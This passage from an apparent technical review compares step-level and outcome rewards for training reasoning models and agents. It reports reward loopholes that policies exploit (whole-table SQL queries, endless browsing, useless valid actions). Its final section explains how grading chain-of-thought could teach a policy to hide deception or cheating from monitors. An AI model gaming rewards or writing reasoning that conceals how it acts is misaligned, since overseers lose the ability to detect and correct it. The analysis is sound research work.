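Singh and colleagues also measured what step credit contributes to an update. They removed the part of the update that could come from weighting whole rollouts differently, leaving the part that depends on credit within a rollout. They then computed the cosine between this remainder and a separate estimate of the direction that improves accuracy (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated). The cosine was 0.84 for the Monte Carlo reward and −0.01 for a PRIME-style reward, the log-ratio between the policy and a reference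 model. Randomly shuffling the Monte Carlo rewards within each rollout also gave −0.01.

This fits the earlier calculation for SPRO, whose rewards have the same form. It doesn't settle the question for PRIME, which trains its PRM separately on outcome labels. Singh and colleagues list a separately trained implicit PRM among the methods they did not test.

Step credit can lower performance even when its direction is right. In another set of runs, the Monte Carlo reward at low weights was equivalent to outcome rewards alone, to within three points, after the same number of updates. At a high weight, it finished 12.4 points behind, although its direction still agreed almost perfectly with the estimate. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times as large as in the low-weight runs, which suggests over-optimisation.

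The baseline's settings also mattered. Doubling the learning rate raised outcome-only accuracy by 1.9 points on Qwen3-0.6B, about as much as PRIME added to GRPO in Cui's experiments. The same change lowered accuracy by about three points on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the learning rate has to be tuned for each model. Choosing problems the policy was expected to solve about half the time gained 1.7 and 0.8 points on two of the six models with the same number of tokens and no step credit.

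Singh and colleagues trained small models on short solutions, where step credit should matter less than in long ones. At the 380-token limit used for the table, 73% of the first rollouts were cut off, so every run was partly learning to finish in time. No independent team appears to have published a comparison of PRIME or a generative PRM with well-tuned outcome rewards at equal compute on any task.

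### Long tasks with one result

Defenders of step rewards can point out that most of this evidence comes from single answers to mathematics problems. Zhang estimates that agents take 10 to more than 100 turns per task and often use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one software engineering setup, agents averaged 64 turns. Eight rollouts of that length contain 512 turns, but the outcome verifier returns only eight results for assigning credit to them.

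GRPO's hidden PRM is also less useful for agents. Two rollouts share credit only while all their earlier tokens match, including the replies from websites and tools, and they rarely match after a few turns. If all the rollouts in a group fail, there's no credit to share. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that every rollout failed in 9 of the first 16 groups on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and in 14 of the first 16 on WebShop.

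In some agent tasks, a simple rule can score the steps. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Every Step Counts*, trained models to answer questions by querying a database in the language SQL. A step consists of some reasoning, a query and the result. If $E(a_t)$ is the set of table cells that the query returns and $E(y)$ the set in the correct result, the step's reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the query is invalid or repeated}, \\ 1 + \dfrac{|E(a_t) \cap E(y)|}{|E(y)|} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

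A query that returns half of the needed cells earns 1.5. The FineStep method averages each step's reward with those of later steps, so that a preparatory query gets some credit for what it makes possible. It then combines this average with the outcome reward.

Averaged over the BIRD and Spider benchmarks, FineStep beat GRPO by 3.3 points with a 4-billion-parameter model, 2.0 with 8 billion and 1.6 with 30 billion. It beat GiGPO, which derives step credit from outcomes alone, by 1.3 points with the 4-billion model and 0.9 with the 8-billion model. FineStep's reward rule has a loophole, because a query that returns a whole table contains all the needed cells and earns the full 2. Averaging the rewards instead of adding them prevents the policy from earning more by repeating variations of such a query.

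Dai and colleagues did not compare FineStep with a PRM because, they explain, existing PRMs don't fit tasks with tool calls and a suitable one would need new training data. This is a good reason to leave out classifiers, but a weaker one to leave out implicit PRMs, which iStar had already adapted to agents.

Fan and colleagues take step credit from a commercial model, Jev 1.13, that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. They neither trained it for these tasks nor gave it step labels. For every step, they ask whether it made progress toward completing the task, and they add the standardised answer to the advantage:

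$$A_t = A_t^{\text{RL}} + w\, \frac{p_t - \text{mean}}{\max(\text{std},\, 0.1)},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of "yes" and the mean and standard deviation cover all steps in the group. As in iStar, the step credit doesn't cancel on average, and it can separate useful steps from useless ones even when every rollout fails.

The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives success rates after 150 rounds of training. Like GiGPO, GraphGPO works out step credit from outcomes, using a graph of the states that the rollouts visited.

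| Method | Source of step credit | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none beyond the outcome | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GiGPO | outcomes, grouped by state | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GraphGPO | outcomes, linked by state | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GRPO with the decision model | a separate model | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GraphGPO with the decision model | both | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

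Step-level credit clearly helps here, with gains over GRPO far larger than those in mathematics. But most of the gain doesn't require a separate reward. GraphGPO alone achieved 94% of the decision model's improvement over GRPO in familiar rooms and outperformed the decision model on WebShop. Adding the decision model to GraphGPO added another 5.5 points in familiar rooms and 2.1 on WebShop. Methods like GraphGPO need different rollouts to pass through the same states, which is common in a small game or shop but probably much rarer on the open web or in a large codebase.

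The scores cost less than \$20 and took under 2% of the training time per run. But the setup needed adjusting for each task. On WebShop, untrained agents usually buy the wrong product, so purchases got low scores and searches got high ones. As a result, the first version of the credit taught the agent to keep browsing. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with others of the same kind, such as purchases with purchases.

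They also tried replacing the decision model with a rule that rejected only invalid, repeated or ineffective actions. After 60 rounds, success in familiar rooms was 11.4% with the rule, 37.1% with plain GRPO and 72.1% with the decision model, in one run each. Under the rule, the agent had learned to look around and check its inventory, which were valid actions but did not help complete the task.

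The decision model's advantage may come partly from its training data, which its developer hasn't disclosed and which could include these two popular benchmarks. The model's input also includes whether each episode succeeded, which may help, although Fan and colleagues report that on ALFWorld the kind of step explains much more of the variation in scores than the outcome does.

### What developers do

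Published training methods for reasoning models tend to use outcome rewards. Feng and colleagues list Kimi 1.5, Open-Reasoner-Zero, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as strong models trained without process supervision. Even DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards each proof as a whole.

DeepSeek's disclosure that it tried process rewards and dropped them is more informative than another developer's silence about step rewards. A developer that describes only its outcome rewards may not have tried step rewards, may have tried them without success, or may use them without disclosing it. A short list of models from early 2025 also can't establish what developers do now, especially for agents, where the case for step credit is stronger.

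Some developers may have a reason unrelated to accuracy to avoid step rewards. OpenAI stated in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that automated graders are not given the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, during reinforcement learning. A PRM for reasoning steps has to take that text as input. If its scores enter the reward, the policy learns to write reasoning that the PRM scores highly, which may no longer reveal how the policy reached its answer. This would make it harder for people monitoring the chain of thought to detect deception or cheating. Written critiques of the reasoning clearly conflict with a rule that keeps the chain of thought from graders, and so does PRIME in effect, because its PRM assigns a reward to every token of the reasoning.

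Step rewards for agents can avoid much of this conflict. Fan's decision model takes only the agent's actions and the environment's replies as input, and Dai's rule checks only queries and their results. Training on these rewards still changes the reasoning that came before a rewarded action, as training on outcome rewards does, but the scorer can't favour reasoning for its wording.
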